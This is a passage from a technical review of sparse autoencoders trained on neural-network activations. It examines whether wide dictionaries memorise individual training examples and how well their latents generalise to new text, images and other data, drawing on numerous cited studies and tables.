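All of these are far above the 2.5 examples per feature at which Jermyn's formula would favour storing examples. But tokens from the same source resemble each other. The video dataset has 1,500 tokens per latent but only 3,000 clips, which is more than five latents per clip. A latent could fire thousands of times, all within one clip. The robot data has the same problem, with more than one latent per episode.

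*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) is an extreme case, with SAEs normally trained on 10 example texts for 500 passes. A property of the text would have to appear in all 10 texts to reach Jermyn's threshold of about 10 occurrences.

Averages also hide rare latents. The 10-million-token rule for dead latents helps put an upper limit on how many of these could be storing passages. A latent that fires once every 10 million tokens fires 4,000 times over 40 billion tokens, so a latent for a passage that occurs once almost certainly counts as dead. Only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 SAE were dead, so at most about 1.1 million could be storing one-off passages, and many of those have probably stopped firing altogether. This limit doesn't apply to passages with thousands of copies, whose latents would count as alive.

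### Which concepts get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how common a concept has to be before it gets a latent. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, passing through the data once. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they ran a short prompt through the model, took the five most active latents on the last token and had Claude explain what activates each one. A person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

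Common concepts almost always had a latent, and the rarest usually did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest SAE, which had about 12 million live latents, that was a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. The curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent nearly coincided for all three SAEs once frequency was rescaled by the number of live latents. Even the widest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

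The frequencies come from a text search of a sample resembling the autoencoder's training data, and the search also counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal. Claude's own training data were similar, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell which of the two datasets matters.

These results suggest how rarely a useful latent can fire. With up to 300 active latents per token, the average live latent in the widest SAE fires at most once every 40,000 tokens. If a latent at the 50% threshold fired only when the text names its concept, it would fire about 300 times less often than that. The real difference is probably smaller, because many such latents also fire on descriptions of the concept.

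If the same threshold applies to the GPT-4 SAE, a concept with a 50% chance of having its own latent occurs about 2,700 times in 40 billion tokens, hundreds of times more than the toy network needed. At least in this comparison, even the rarest concepts with their own latents are common enough to be general patterns.

Wider dictionaries need more data to keep that margin. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. In their SAEs, the share of dead latents, which never became useful, rose from 2% at 1 million latents to 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. They expected better training methods to reduce this share, and the 7% in the GPT-4 SAE supports that expectation. A high share of dead latents is therefore not by itself evidence of too little data.

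In practice, data have grown more slowly than width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to settle grew roughly as width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, an SAE ten times as wide needs only about 4.5 times as many tokens, so each latent gets less than half as many. They note that this trend must end, because otherwise each latent would get almost no training signal. But it could continue until about 10¹⁴ latents before reaching ten tokens per latent, starting from the 2,500 tokens per latent of their 16-million-latent SAE. That SAE had not finished converging, so 2,500 is probably too low a starting point.

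### What older theory says about the amount of data

Researchers studied how many samples a dictionary needs long before SAEs. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, mention the memorising solution as the obvious way to fit the training data when the dictionary can be as large as the sample. They add that it will probably disappoint on new data. Their theorem limits how much larger the average error on new data can be than on the training data. For p dictionary entries, n dimensions and m samples, the limit is of order

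√(np log(mλ) / m)

where λ is the largest allowed sum of strengths. What matters is mostly m/p, the number of samples per entry, compared with the number of dimensions.

For real SAEs the guarantee is weak. With Bloom's 25,000 latents, 768 dimensions and 300 million tokens, the explicit version of the formula allows a gap of about 0.6 for activations of length one, where outputting zeros gives an error of 1. The real gap is probably much smaller, because the theorem covers every possible dictionary, including the worst. The theorem also assumes independent samples and the best possible strengths, which an SAE's encoder may not find. *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) derives a similar rate for a broad family of methods. At that rate, halving the guaranteed gap takes slightly more than four times as much data.

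Reconstructing new data well is a weaker goal than finding the right features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives one set of conditions for identifying the features, which requires at least as many data points as features. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013) cites a result that, when the data is sparse enough, a number of samples proportional to the number of dictionary entries times the number of dimensions is enough for almost all dictionaries. Counting unknowns suggests that a fixed number of samples per entry might be enough, which would agree with the reasoning of Templeton and colleagues.

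A dictionary with more entries than there are true features can still find those features if there is enough data. In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) made 300 samples, each combining three of 70 true directions, and learned dictionaries with 70 to 500 entries. Each true direction occurred about 13 times on average. Adding entries beyond 70 at first lowered the error on new samples and brought the closest learned entries nearer to the true directions. With still more entries, the dictionary fitted the training samples perfectly, but its error on new samples rose. Larger training sets reduced the errors both on new samples and in recovering the true directions. A moderate surplus of latents can therefore help an SAE learn general features, because there are more chances to find each one during training.

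### Training on the same activations many times

Early SAEs for language models were trained on little data by current standards. Those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) were trained on 5 to 50 million activations, with one to three passes through the data. Gao and colleagues trained some of their comparison SAEs with six or eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens.

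Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested repetition directly in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, using 96 training runs on Llama 3.1 8B. They fixed the total number of activations processed at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion and varied how many were distinct, from all of them to a small set repeated 128 times. The SAEs had about 16,000 to 128,000 latents, with an average of 32 active per token. The main measure was explained variance, the share of variation in held-out activations that the SAE reconstructs.

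| Latents | Explained variance, 1 million distinct activations | Explained variance, 128 million distinct activations |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.580 | 0.639 |
| 32,000 | 0.587 | 0.661 |
| 64,000 | 0.586 | 0.665 |

The SAEs in both columns processed 128 million activations in total. With only 1 million distinct activations, doubling the width from 32,000 to 64,000 latents brought no improvement, which suggests that the extra latents learned nothing that helped on new text. But none of the SAEs failed badly. Even with 64,000 latents, there were about 15 distinct activations for every latent, and the average latent fired on nearly 500 distinct activations. The digit experiment was a harsher test, with many more passes through far fewer examples.

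The amount of distinct data an SAE could benefit from grew in proportion to its width. At the largest budget, explained variance came within 0.005 of its best value with 20 million distinct activations for 16,000 latents and 160 million for 128,000, or about 1,200 per latent each. Similar tests at one width gave about 1,200 per latent for Python code and 2,400 for mathematical text. Wider SAEs also gained less from repetition. In the formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted, doubling the width reduces the number of useful passes over the data by about 31%. Each configuration had only one training run, so small differences may be noise.

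SAEs may need more data to learn stable latents than to reconstruct activations well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 25 million activations was already close to that with 500 million. The researchers also paired each latent with its best counterpart in the SAE trained on 500 million and counted a match if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In a BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents, the share of latents with a match rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

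The unmatched latents are not necessarily memorised examples. With at least 80 active latents per token, the average latent fired more than 24,000 times even in the smallest run. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random initialisations learn substantially different latents, so some mismatch would remain even with unlimited data. Still, a researcher who interprets individual latents from a small run may be describing something that more data would change.

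More data did not reliably reduce absorption in either study. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption rose with the number of distinct activations for two of the three widths they tested. In the other study, SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption. One possible reason is that an SAE has to learn a specific latent before that latent can take over cases from a general one.

Both studies varied the whole dataset evenly, so they did not test what happens when some passages have many more copies than others. Jermyn's formula and the theorem about duplicates suggest that memorisation is more likely in that case. Applied roughly to the GPT-4 SAE, the formula gives a threshold of about 1,000 copies. This is far above the four copies at which storing a passage shortens the description length, because here the stored passage has to displace another latent. But the formula assumes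 that all latents fire equally often. At an L0 of 32, a latent at the 50% threshold for concepts would fire about 1/32 as often as the average latent, so about 30 copies might be enough to displace it.

Some passages in web text, such as standard licences, have that many copies, but the language model has probably memorised them too. To separate the SAE's memorisation from the language model's, a researcher could add copies of a new passage to the SAE's training data only and see how many it takes before a latent for that passage appears.

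## How specific are the latents in real wide dictionaries?

The average latent in most published dictionaries fires thousands of times, but we can learn little from an average about what individual latents respond to. Researchers have studied this more directly by comparing wide SAEs with narrow ones, breaking latents into parts, counting latents that respond to single words, and testing whether latents keep splitting as the dictionary widens.

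### Moving latents from a wide SAE to a narrow one

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. They then added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, a method they call stitching. Reconstruction improves if the added latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacks, but gets worse if the narrow SAE already represents that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. The paper calls the first kind "novel latents" and the second kind "reconstruction latents".

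One novel latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents responds to "make sure". The closest latent in the SAE with 768 latents responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions is only 0.35. On tokens that activate the "make sure" latent, squared error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens for the 768-latent SAE, but 0.29 higher for the 1,536-latent SAE.

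Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the experimenters instead counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrow SAE was at most 0.7. Bussmann and Leask had earlier checked this rule in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* by adding each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time.

| Group | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
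|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

By this count, 43% of the latents are novel. (The post's summary gives about 35%, which does not match its table.) The rule works well for novel latents, but nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Adding all 657 novel latents at once lowered the error by almost 10%.

The share of novel latents probably stayed near 40% in wider SAEs. Bussmann and Leask went through the SAEs in order of width and kept each latent whose similarity to every latent already kept was below 0.7. They kept 40,214 of the 97,536 latents in the seven SAEs up to a width of 49,152. Wider dictionaries therefore seem to add a good deal of new information as well as dividing what smaller ones already captured.

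These shares depend on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, adding latents began to do harm at a similarity of about 0.4. Retraining alone also makes a small difference. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, about 6% of latents had no match above 0.7.

A latent can be novel without being general. A datapoint feature would probably resemble nothing in the narrow SAE, and adding it would lower the error on its own example, so it would count as novel. The novel latents in the SAE with 1,536 latents are unlikely to be datapoint features, because every latent in the table changed the error and so must have fired on the test text. In a dictionary with millions of latents, the same test could not distinguish a latent for a rare concept from one for a memorised passage.

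### The number of active latents stays the same

If an SAE memorised its training data, it would reconstruct each token with a single latent. The eight GPT-2 SAEs are useful for checking this because Leask and colleagues trained them all on 300 million tokens with the same L1 penalty.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
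| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

L0 hardly changed between 3,072 and 98,304 latents, so the wider dictionaries show no sign of moving towards one active latent per token. Stitching helps to explain why, because adding novel latents from a wider SAE raises L0, while replacing a group of latents with their finer counterparts almost always lowers it. The two effects roughly cancel at these widths. A steady L0 doesn't rule out a small number of memorised passages, but the typical token activates more than 40 latents even in the widest dictionary, where the average latent fired about 134,000 times during training.

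In a comment on their post, one of the experimenters described how a latent for days of the week split in a wider dictionary. The SAE with 768 latents had a single such latent. The SAE with 49,152 latents, 64 times as wide, had seven that each responded to a different day and three more that responded to several days. The direction of the original latent was close to the average of the seven single-day directions.

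### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in a narrower one, which suggests that each wide latent combines several narrow ones. To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained the small second SAE described earlier, which they call a meta-SAE. It rebuilds the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 parts. It broke up the Einstein latent, and it also divided a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

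They tested whether such parts were meaningful by giving a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asking which of five latents the parts belonged to. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The meta-SAE's parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width trained on GPT-2's activations. This suggests that the parts were not just memorised directions, which was a risk because the meta-SAE made 2,000 passes over only 49,152 training examples. Replacing the parts' directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary therefore appear to be combinations of latents that a narrower dictionary learns separately.

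However, the meta-SAE could not have identified a memorised passage. GPT-2's activation for one token is a sum of many features, so a latent that stored that activation would also break into familiar parts. A large number of parts might have distinguished such a latent, because the SAE with 3,072 latents uses about 42 of them to reconstruct a whole activation. But the experimenters had set the average at four parts per latent, which left much of the variance unexplained.

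Dividing concepts more finely also affects how researchers can use a dictionary. Leask and colleagues deleted up to 50 latents related to a concept and measured how selectively this damaged classifiers for that concept. The damage generally became less selective as width increased, though not at every step. When they instead used the single best latent as a classifier, the effect of width varied between datasets.

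### Latents for a single word

Latents for a single word are among the narrowest that still have a clear meaning. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that, across 3.5 million latents in five models, single-word latents are concentrated in layer 0 and are much rarer in larger models. Cho and colleagues found the same in their larger sample. Of the 364 single-word latents in GPT-2 Small, 91% were in the layer 0 SAE.

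That location matters for judging memorisation. At the start of GPT-2, the network has not yet moved information between tokens, so an activation depends only on the token and its position. A latent that stored one of these activations would also fire on nearly every other use of the same word. In later layers, activations also reflect the surrounding text, so a latent that stored one could be specific to a single passage.

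Only 364 of the 294,912 latents in the twelve GPT-2 dictionaries (0.12%) are single-word latents. Cho and colleagues counted 4,227 when they also accepted fragments of words, and 7,171 (still only 2.4%) when they relaxed their other two criteria too.

The decline in larger models is harder to interpret because the dictionaries did not grow with the models. The shares below come from Cho and colleagues, who divide the number of single-word latents by the width of one layer's dictionary.

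| Model | Reported share | Latents per dimension of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.48% | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47% | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14% | 4.6 |

Larger models probably also represent more features, so a dictionary of fixed width has fewer latents left for individual words. Cho and colleagues report that the share rises with width, though less than proportionally. The decline may therefore come more from dictionaries being narrow relative to the model than from how large models represent words.

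The number of single-word latents found also depends on the type of SAE. They were 46 times as common in the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries as in those for Llama 3.1 8B. At least part of this gap comes from the test, which relies on a pattern in activation strengths. The Llama SAEs were trained with TopK and later converted to use thresholds, which changed that pattern.

A latent for one word can be very narrow and still respond to many different texts. About two thirds of single-word latents are for words ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. By the usual rule of thumb for English, the 10,000th most common word is about one in every 100,000 words, so it occurs roughly 3,000 times in 300 million tokens. Those uses come from many documents and follow many different words.

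### Does narrowing level off?

If latents stop dividing once they match the distinctions a network makes, the number in use should level off as the dictionary widens. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this by training SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. The network had three tasks, each requiring it to report whether the number of ones among four particular bits was odd or even, which limits how many meaningful features there can be.

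With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every width tested, which the experimenters attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. This pattern agrees with Dorrell's stopping test, under which a new latent lowers the loss only if it can reduce an error larger than the penalty's weight. When the penalty is weak, a new latent can therefore lower the loss by reducing even a very small error.

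The plateau says little about rare latents, however, because Bereska and colleagues did not count latents one by one. They calculated an effective number,

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation strength. If 100 latents are equally active, F is 100. If another 10,000 latents then take 1% of the total activation between them, F rises only to about 111. Thousands of latents for single examples could therefore appear without visibly changing the result. In an SAE for the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active but the effective number was 5,600.

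In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) did count individual latents. They collected 50,000 vectors from an image generator, each describing how to adjust the representation of the word "monster" to make one generated picture more like another. They then trained SAEs of six widths on these vectors, with 32 latents active at a time, and counted every latent that was active on at least one vector.

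| Latents | Active at least once | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

A dictionary 32 times as wide had only about six times as many active latents. Each doubling of the width increased the number of active latents by between 41% and 49%, and this growth showed no clear sign of slowing.

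The last row is the most informative about memorising because the dictionary had more latents than training examples, so it could have given every vector its own latent. Instead, it used fewer than one latent for every five vectors, and each active latent responded to about 173 vectors on average. Some latents could still have responded to only one vector, which the average would not show.

The unused latents may also reflect a failure of training, since Gao and colleagues kept far more latents alive with their countermeasures. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of live latents also grew much more slowly than width, rising about 12-fold as width rose from 1 million to 34 million latents. Methods that revive dead latents might therefore produce finer divisions, or more memorising, than we would expect from the *ELROND* counts.

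### Small collections of documents and scans

Most language-model SAEs receive hundreds of activations from each document, which makes it hard to tell when a latent represents a single document. Joh and Yu (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Top Words* by representing each document with one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on three collections: 12,561 Reuters news stories, 18,846 newsgroup posts and 46,985 scientific abstracts. Their widest dictionaries had 20,480 latents, more than the number of news stories or newsgroup posts.

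The test of whether a latent was interpretable used two language models. One described the latent from example documents, and the other used that description to predict whether the latent was active on 30 documents that activated it and 30 that did not. A latent passed if the predictions reached an F1 score of at least 0.80.

| Collection | Active latents per document | Average documents per latent in the widest SAE | Passed, 2,048 latents | Passed, 20,480 latents |
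|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 4 | 2.5 | 277 | 190 |
| Newsgroup posts | 4 | 3.7 | 453 | 307 |
| Abstracts | 4 | 9.2 | 686 | 1,254 |
| News stories | 32 | 20 | 285 | 1,090 |
| Newsgroup posts | 32 | 29 | 282 | 1,923 |
| Abstracts | 32 | 73 | 773 | 5,082 |

Widening the dictionary usually reduced the number of interpretable latents when there were few documents per latent, and increased it when there were many. There was no sharp threshold. The number rose for abstracts even at about nine documents per latent, but fell from 577 to 512 at about 15 for newsgroup posts with 16 active latents per document. It rose in every comparison with 18 or more documents per latent. This is loosely consistent with Jermyn's toy experiments, in which a network needed about ten occurrences to learn a general pattern.

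The test itself could produce much the same result, though. It requires 30 documents that activate the latent, so a latent for a single document could never pass, and neither could one for a real theme that only ten documents share. Latents that fail may also be dead or badly described, so subtracting the number that pass from the dictionary's width does not give the number of memorised documents.

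Medical images pose a similar problem, with many activations from few patients. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained SAEs on models that outline tumours in brain scans. They compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation, using scans of adults with tumours. The narrowest had broader latents that were harder to interpret. The widest split features further and had far more dead latents, so they chose the middle width.

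In the chosen dictionaries, several latents covered the same type of tumour region but differed in properties such as which side of the brain it was on or how spread out it was. New patients could share these properties. But the adult dataset has only 1,251 scans, and the dataset from sub-Saharan Africa has 60. As with the video clips, a latent could fire thousands of times within a single case. This would show up in a count of distinct patients per latent, but not in the reported shares of dead latents.

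### Dictionaries trained on known features

With artificial data, researchers can check latents against the features that produced it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features present in each sample. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature occurs only if a more general one does.

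They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They deliberately used fewer latents than features, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than features too. They matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and measured how well the latent detected it. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

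Lowering L0, the number of latents that could be active at once, made latents miss more occurrences of their features, while raising it made them fire more often on samples without the feature. So lowering L0 alone can make a latent too narrow, even in a dictionary with only a quarter as many latents as there are features.

An SAE can reconstruct its data well without finding the right features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, reconstructed the data best but matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the features less well. This is probably because the SAEs exploited chance overlaps between feature directions.

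*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap on the same benchmark. With k = 100, BatchTopK SAEs explained 89% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents was only 0.49. For TopK SAEs, the figures were 95% and 0.83. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest similarity, although they matched the features best in the original study. The two studies used different training settings and measures, so their rankings of SAE types are not directly comparable.

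The benchmark has so far provided little evidence about width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained all their SAEs with 4,096 latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same width and assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. Memorising was also unlikely in the original study because even the rarest features were set to appear in one sample in 2,000, or about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

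Researchers could use the same data generator to test directly for memorisation. They could train SAEs with more than 16,384 latents on a small, fixed set of samples and check whether each latent's direction is closer to a true feature or to one training sample. Sulam, You and Zhu ran a similar but much smaller experiment with 70 true directions.

### The missing count

None of these studies counts how many latents in a large language-model SAE fire on one training document and never on held-out text, which is the measurement most needed to answer the question. The rough limit from the share of dead latents cannot replace this count, because it does not cover passages with many copies.

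Such a count would need little storage. For each latent, a researcher would record only the first document that activates it and whether any other document does. One pass through the deduplicated training data would identify the latents that activate on a single document, and the researcher could then test those latents on held-out text.

A latent specific to one example may also respond weakly to similar inputs, so counting every activation above zero as firing could make it look general. Counting only activations above, say, half of the latent's maximum would identify more of these latents.

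The held-out sample would also have to be about three times as large as the training set to have a 95% chance of including a real pattern that occurs on average in one training document. Repeating the count for SAEs of several widths trained on the same text would show whether wider dictionaries have more single-document latents.

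## Do the latents still work on data the dictionary was not trained on?

Nobody has made that count yet, but several studies have run trained SAEs on data outside their training set. Data can be new in three ways, and a dictionary can work on data that is new in one way but fail on data that is new in another.

### Three kinds of new data

The easiest test is to run the SAE on new text from the collection it was trained on, such as more English web pages. A latent for a general pattern should fire about as often as before, while a datapoint feature does not fire unless the new text contains a copy of its example. A dictionary that has memorised its training data must therefore fail this test, provided the researcher checks individual latents. Reconstruction error is not enough to detect memorisation, since the whole-digit dictionaries for MNIST reconstructed new digits as accurately as the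 others did.

A harder test uses data from another source, such as French text or computer code. Latents for English idioms will have nothing to activate on there, and other latents may activate on something unrelated to their usual meaning.

Another test uses new combinations of familiar parts. The dictionary with one latent per colour-shape pair passes the easiest test but fails this one, because it cannot fully rebuild a pair missing from its training data.

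An SAE that works on held-out data has done more than memorise examples, even if it fails on data from another source or on new combinations. Such a failure means that its latents generalise only within the range of data, or the combinations, that occurred in training.

On held-out data, reconstruction holds up fairly well, even for the SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues trained on only 1 million distinct activations.

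### English passes a test that French and code fail

Whether one latent is nested inside another depends on the data as well as the dictionary, so Dorrell checked the condition on nested latents on several datasets, using an SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The SAE was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On that dataset, no pair of the tested latents broke the condition, and neither did groups of up to 100 latents tested together. English Wikipedia also produced no violations among pairs, which is better evidence about new text. French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and code all produced some violations.

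In one example, the outer latent responds to French loan words. These are rare in English, so a latent for words like "as" and "like" often fires without it. On French Wikipedia, the loan-word latent fires so widely that it is active whenever the "as" and "like" latent is. That latent is therefore nested inside the loan-word latent, which breaks the condition.

One latent responds to stray spaces in prose and to indentation in code. Another responds to islands and beaches in web text, but in code it fires inside nested indentation, and only when the first latent is also active. A researcher who had labelled the second latent from web pages would expect it not to fire on source code.

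A violation shows that an ideal SAE trained on the new data would have arranged its latents differently, but it doesn't show that the existing latents are too narrow. The loan-word latent arguably still detects French, and the new data contains far more French.

Passing the test doesn't rule out memorising either. If each training example has its own latent, no two latents are ever active together, so every pair passes easily on the training data. The condition measures how well a dictionary suits a dataset, and Dorrell suggests using it to check whether a dictionary still fits its data, since it takes little compute. It also detected a mismatch between layers, as violations increased with distance from layer 8 when Dorrell ran the SAE on activations from other layers of GPT-2.

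### Labels written for one kind of text

Researchers usually work with a latent's label, a short description based on some of the inputs that activate it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels based on chat conversations also fit other text. They used an SAE with 65,536 latents for the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Both the SAE's training data and the labels came from a collection of a million conversations.

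The test used 1,000 documents from each of three sources: biology abstracts, GPT-5's answers to chat prompts, and the Pile, a varied collection of text. It covered a sample of 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the documents. A language model decided which documents fitted each latent's label, and an F1 score measured how well those decisions agreed with the latent's activity. The scores had a similar distribution on all three sources. An SAE for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was about as stable across sources, but its scores varied more from latent to latent.

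Jiang and colleagues conclude that latents are fairly robust to a change of domain. But the sample contained only very common latents, which excludes any latent for a rare concept or a memorised passage. Stable scores can also be low, and they think that raising the scores will take changes to SAEs that are more fundamental than using a larger language model.

The type of text mattered more when Jiang and colleagues used latents for search. They ranked 10,000 texts by a property such as hedging or repetition, using the latents whose labels best matched the query. Relative to other search methods, the SAE did better on chat answers, reasoning traces and the Pile, which they consider similar to its training data, than on biology abstracts and short stories. Rewriting the labels with examples from both the Pile and the chat collection improved the results on similar datasets, so some of the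 poor transfer came from the labels rather than the latents.

Even on biology abstracts, results varied widely between queries. For abstracts about new drugs, the SAE had an average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) of 0.86, compared with 0.60 for a search based on OpenAI's text embeddings. For abstracts reporting data from natural environments, the SAE scored 0.18 and the embedding search 0.49, although the best-matching label mentioned natural conditions.

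A good score on held-out data can also overstate how well a label describes a latent. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that detect first letters in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They had a language model write a short rule for each latent they chose and then apply the rule to tokens it had not been shown. For a latent that covered the letter B, the rule had an F1 score of 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary. The latent also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox".

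The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of their true proportions, which favours rules that are too broad. If matching tokens are rare in the vocabulary but common in the sample, false matches lower the score only slightly. Joh and Yu used a similarly balanced sample, so their scores may also overstate how well the descriptions would work on a whole collection.

### Classifiers built from latents

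Researchers can avoid labels by training a classifier directly on the strengths of the latents, and they usually compare it with a linear probe trained on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence that probes do better on data unlike the training data. Jiang and colleagues note that one latent in the same study separated human-written from AI-generated text but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so the distinction might not carry over to another dataset.

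Heindrich and colleagues (2025) did a case study of answerability, or whether a question can be answered. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs trained on general data often fail to find concepts that hold across domains or layers. They also mention more stable transfer in specialised fields such as pathology and medical question answering.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran Kantamneni's classification task on eight text datasets. On Pythia-70M, classifiers using SAE latents and those using raw activations both averaged 92.2% accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 94.6% for a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and 95.6% for raw activations. The test texts came from the same datasets as the classifiers' training texts, so this comparison tests the easiest kind of generalisation. The Gemma SAE lost a little information that the classifier could have used, but neither SAE showed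 any sign of failing on new text.

The most favourable results on unfamiliar data come from images. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, using one activation per image. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on other sets of images with the same labels. The table gives percentage accuracy for three vision models, with and without an SAE.

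| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 + SAE | CLIP | CLIP + SAE | ResNet | ResNet + SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Photographs selected to be difficult | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

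For DINOv2, the SAE improved accuracy on three of the four unfamiliar sets but lowered it by almost nine points on artworks. For CLIP, it helped on two of the four, and for ResNet it made every result worse. Olson and colleagues attribute the ResNet results to the network itself, which was trained only on ImageNet. Its accuracy on the difficult photographs was already only 5% without an SAE, so the SAE cannot have caused most of the errors there.

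The gains for DINOv2 may be overstated, because Olson and colleagues did not tune the classifiers extensively and suspect that tuning would help the raw activations. They also trained SAEs without a sparsity penalty, and these performed about as well as the raw activations. This suggests that the gains came from sparsity and not just from giving the classifier more inputs.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. A linear classifier trained on DINOv3 activations achieved an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for TopK SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. They warn that the classifier received more supervision. It used the labels to set a weight for every number in the activation, while the SAE method used them only to choose latents, and counted an image as a match if all the chosen latents fired. The classifier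 was also scored on the same images it was trained on. The gap therefore shows that simple combinations of latents separate the classes less cleanly than the activations allow, but it is weak evidence about performance on new data.

A reliable detector should also stay inactive on inputs outside its class. Zhang and colleagues tested this with artificial activations outside the range of the real ones. When these made up 20% of the evaluation, only 2.2% of them fell within the regions that the chosen latents assigned to the Imagenette classes. But giving the artificial activations more weight when choosing latents raised the error on real images from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs and from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs.

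### New combinations of familiar parts

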